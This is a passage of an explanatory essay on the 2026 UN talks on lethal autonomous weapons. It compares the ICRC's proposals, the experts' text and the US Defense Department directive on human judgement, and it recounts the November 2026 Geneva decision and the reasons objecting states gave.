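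The draft that the experts started from in July went further, requiring a weapon's functioning to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, according to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Traceability there concerned how the weapon worked, not the user's reasons for a particular death. The ICRC called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations but regretted that it did not ban weapons that target people and that the experts had removed earlier drafts' restriction to objects that are military by nature. The ICRC proposed a clause against weapons triggered by a person's "presence, proximity or contact", the same terms that define an anti-personnel mine in the Mine Ban Treaty. In den Bosch's summary of the final text mentions no such ban.

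The experts cut more in the final days, which they could do because, as the expert group's *Rolling text* (2025) states, "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". On 3 September, In den Bosch explained some of the changes, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He had deleted one paragraph because some delegations rejected the word "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. Some delegations also complained that terms in the paragraph on predictability and traceability had no agreed meaning in the law of war. He tried to clarify the terms, but they were dropped.

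Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists the references that negotiators removed from the July draft or the revisions: those to design and development, to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and to ethical considerations. Human Rights Watch says that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening the text. Austria complained to the preparatory meeting about last-minute changes by "a few delegations" but did not name them.

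Removing ethical considerations matters most for the claim that a human decision is owed to the person killed. The final text treats human judgement as a way to comply with the law. This reason for requiring it would weaken if a machine one day complied better without it, but a duty to the victim would not weaken.

### The American directive

The United States has its own policy, Defense Department Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The January 2023 version requires that the design of autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". The directive binds the department's staff and contractors, and the department can change it without other countries' agreement.

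In a 2018 paper for the CCW's experts, the United States explained that the "appropriate" level of judgement can vary between weapons, missions and even functions of the same weapon, and need not include manual control. A captain who switches on a ship's missile defence may therefore have exercised enough judgement for every shot that follows.

One of the directive's requirements comes close to traceability, in the sense used in the arguments about human intention. Testing must show that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time and an area consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator. A weapon that cannot do this must stop or request further input from the operator. But the directive sets no maximum time or area, so a commander who intends drones to search a province for two days can satisfy the requirement even if she hasn't considered most of what they might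 find.

The directive does not ban weapons that target people. Senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before the armed forces field it, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for urgent military need. Some supervised weapons are exempt, including those that defend a crewed ship or base against sudden attacks, but only if they target objects. An automatic sentry gun that fired at soldiers would therefore need senior approval, while a gun that shot down missiles might not.

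The directive does not list human dignity among its requirements. It does refer to the department's ethical principles for AI, which say that systems should be reliable and "traceable", meaning that staff understand the technology and can audit how it was developed. The United States wants its own AI to have some of the qualities that the experts cut from their text. This isn't necessarily inconsistent, since a government can accept a standard at home and still not want other states to interpret it.

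### The three texts compared

| | ICRC's proposals | Experts' text (2026) | US directive (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable weapons | Banned | Use and expected effects must be understandable | Must work as expected in realistic tests |
| Weapons that target people | Banned | No ban in the July draft or the chair's summary | Allowed, normally after senior review |
| Types of object | Military by nature only | Restriction removed | No general restriction |
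| Area and duration | Strict limits | Builds on a 2023 report that advises limits when necessary | Must match the commander's intentions |
| Human judgement | Before activation, covering every possible strike | Required to ensure lawful use | "Appropriate levels" |
| New decision for each strike | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Dignity or ethics | Ethics supports the ban on targeting people | Reference to ethics removed | General principles for AI, but not dignity |

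None of the three proposals requires a human to decide on each strike after activation, a requirement that would amount to banning autonomous weapons altogether. Someone who believes that every victim is owed an individual decision will therefore find all three inadequate. Even the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people would not protect a tank's crew from a munition that recognises tanks.

The differences are large for someone who thinks a general intention can be enough. The ICRC's limits would require the user's intention to be narrow. The American directive addresses whether the weapon will do what she intends, but allows her intention to be very broad. The experts' text falls somewhere between the two, closer to one or the other depending on how governments interpret "control and human judgement".

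Before the experts adopted their report, Türkiye's representative said that these words create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use, according to a United Nations transcript. She also said that a weapon may perform autonomous functions within a mission that a human has authorised beforehand. This interpretation allows a ten-minute flight over a known battlefield, but it might also allow the two-day search.

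### Geneva, November 2026

The parties to the CCW met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the experts' text. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), campaigners called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

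They did not succeed. In the early hours of 21 November, the conference instead gave the experts 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument. Anews reported that the experts are to recommend its legal form in 2028, and that it could be a binding protocol. The conference president, Julien Thoni, told reporters that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

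The new mandate is a small step forward. The experts previously had to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument (United Nations, 2025), and now they are to write the instrument itself. But its subject is how to apply the law of war to autonomous weapons, along with "other possible measures". Governments that want it to mention ethics or dignity will have to persuade the states that have just removed such a reference.

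A month earlier, 163 states had backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument in the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's committee on disarmament. Other counts of support are much lower. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations in September, 70 of them among the CCW's 128 parties, and the coalition Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 that supported a treaty at the November conference. The figures measure different things, because a vote for a General Assembly resolution does not bind a government to anything, and some states that can vote there do not belong to the CCW.

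The CCW decides by consensus, so a handful of states can stop what most of the others want. Reports differ about which states did so in November:

- Khaama Press, relaying Reuters, names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of the proposed approach.
- Yeni Şafak, relaying the Swiss broadcaster RTS, says that the United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement.
- The Guardian, as relayed by the Ukrainian site LB.ua, says that Russia actively obstructed the talks by dragging them out, while the United States did not support binding rules.
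- AP reports that activists accused both powers of blocking stronger language, but that they blamed Russia for most of the obstruction.

These reports agree that Russia and the United States opposed a commitment to binding rules. The claim that Russia also delayed the proceedings has some support, though AP attributes it to advocacy groups. Israel's role in November is less certain, but Human Rights Watch's *UN: Start Talks on Treaty to Ban ‘Killer Robots’* (2025) had already listed Israel, India, Russia and the United States as states that repeatedly blocked negotiations. Outsiders cannot easily check these accounts, because consensus leaves no record of votes and, according to Stop Killer Robots, the organisers excluded observers from many of the discussions.

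### The objecting states' reasons

According to the United Nations transcript, Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that existing law fully applies to autonomous weapons and that it sees no convincing argument for extra restrictions before anyone has shown a need for them. It also expects the weapons to reduce the harm war does. Russia accepts that human control is important but wants each state to choose what form it takes.

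The United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding international rules, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, and the United States sought flexibility on human judgement in the experts' text. In another 2018 paper, it argued that autonomy could make attacks more accurate and spare civilians. Türkiye has not joined the first Additional Protocol and does not want the experts' text used as evidence that the protocol's rules bind it anyway. It also wants to keep its arms industry from having to share source code or training data.

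These reasons deserve consideration. A rule written for today's sensors might forbid a future weapon that would kill fewer civilians, and a state that fears its neighbour has grounds for not giving up a weapon first. The ICRC also derives many of its proposed limits from existing law, so governments can ask why they need a treaty to repeat them.

The ICRC answers that governments disagree about what existing law requires, so a treaty would clarify their duties. The dispute over the experts' text supports this answer. If everyone already agreed that a user must be able to predict what her weapon will do, there would have been little reason to fight over the word "predictability". The answer is weaker for the ban on targeting people, because that ban would go beyond what all states accept as law. The ban's defenders have to argue for it as a new rule, on the grounds that machines will make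 too many mistakes about people or that people should not die in this way.

Governments that want stricter rules could also negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as they did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Stop Killer Robots has suggested starting in the General Assembly. A majority could then adopt the ICRC's two bans without the agreement of Russia or the United States. But neither state has joined the treaties on mines and cluster munitions, and neither would be likely to join this one. It would then not bind two of the armies best able to build automatic sentry guns, though it might still make the guns harder to sell and more shameful to use.
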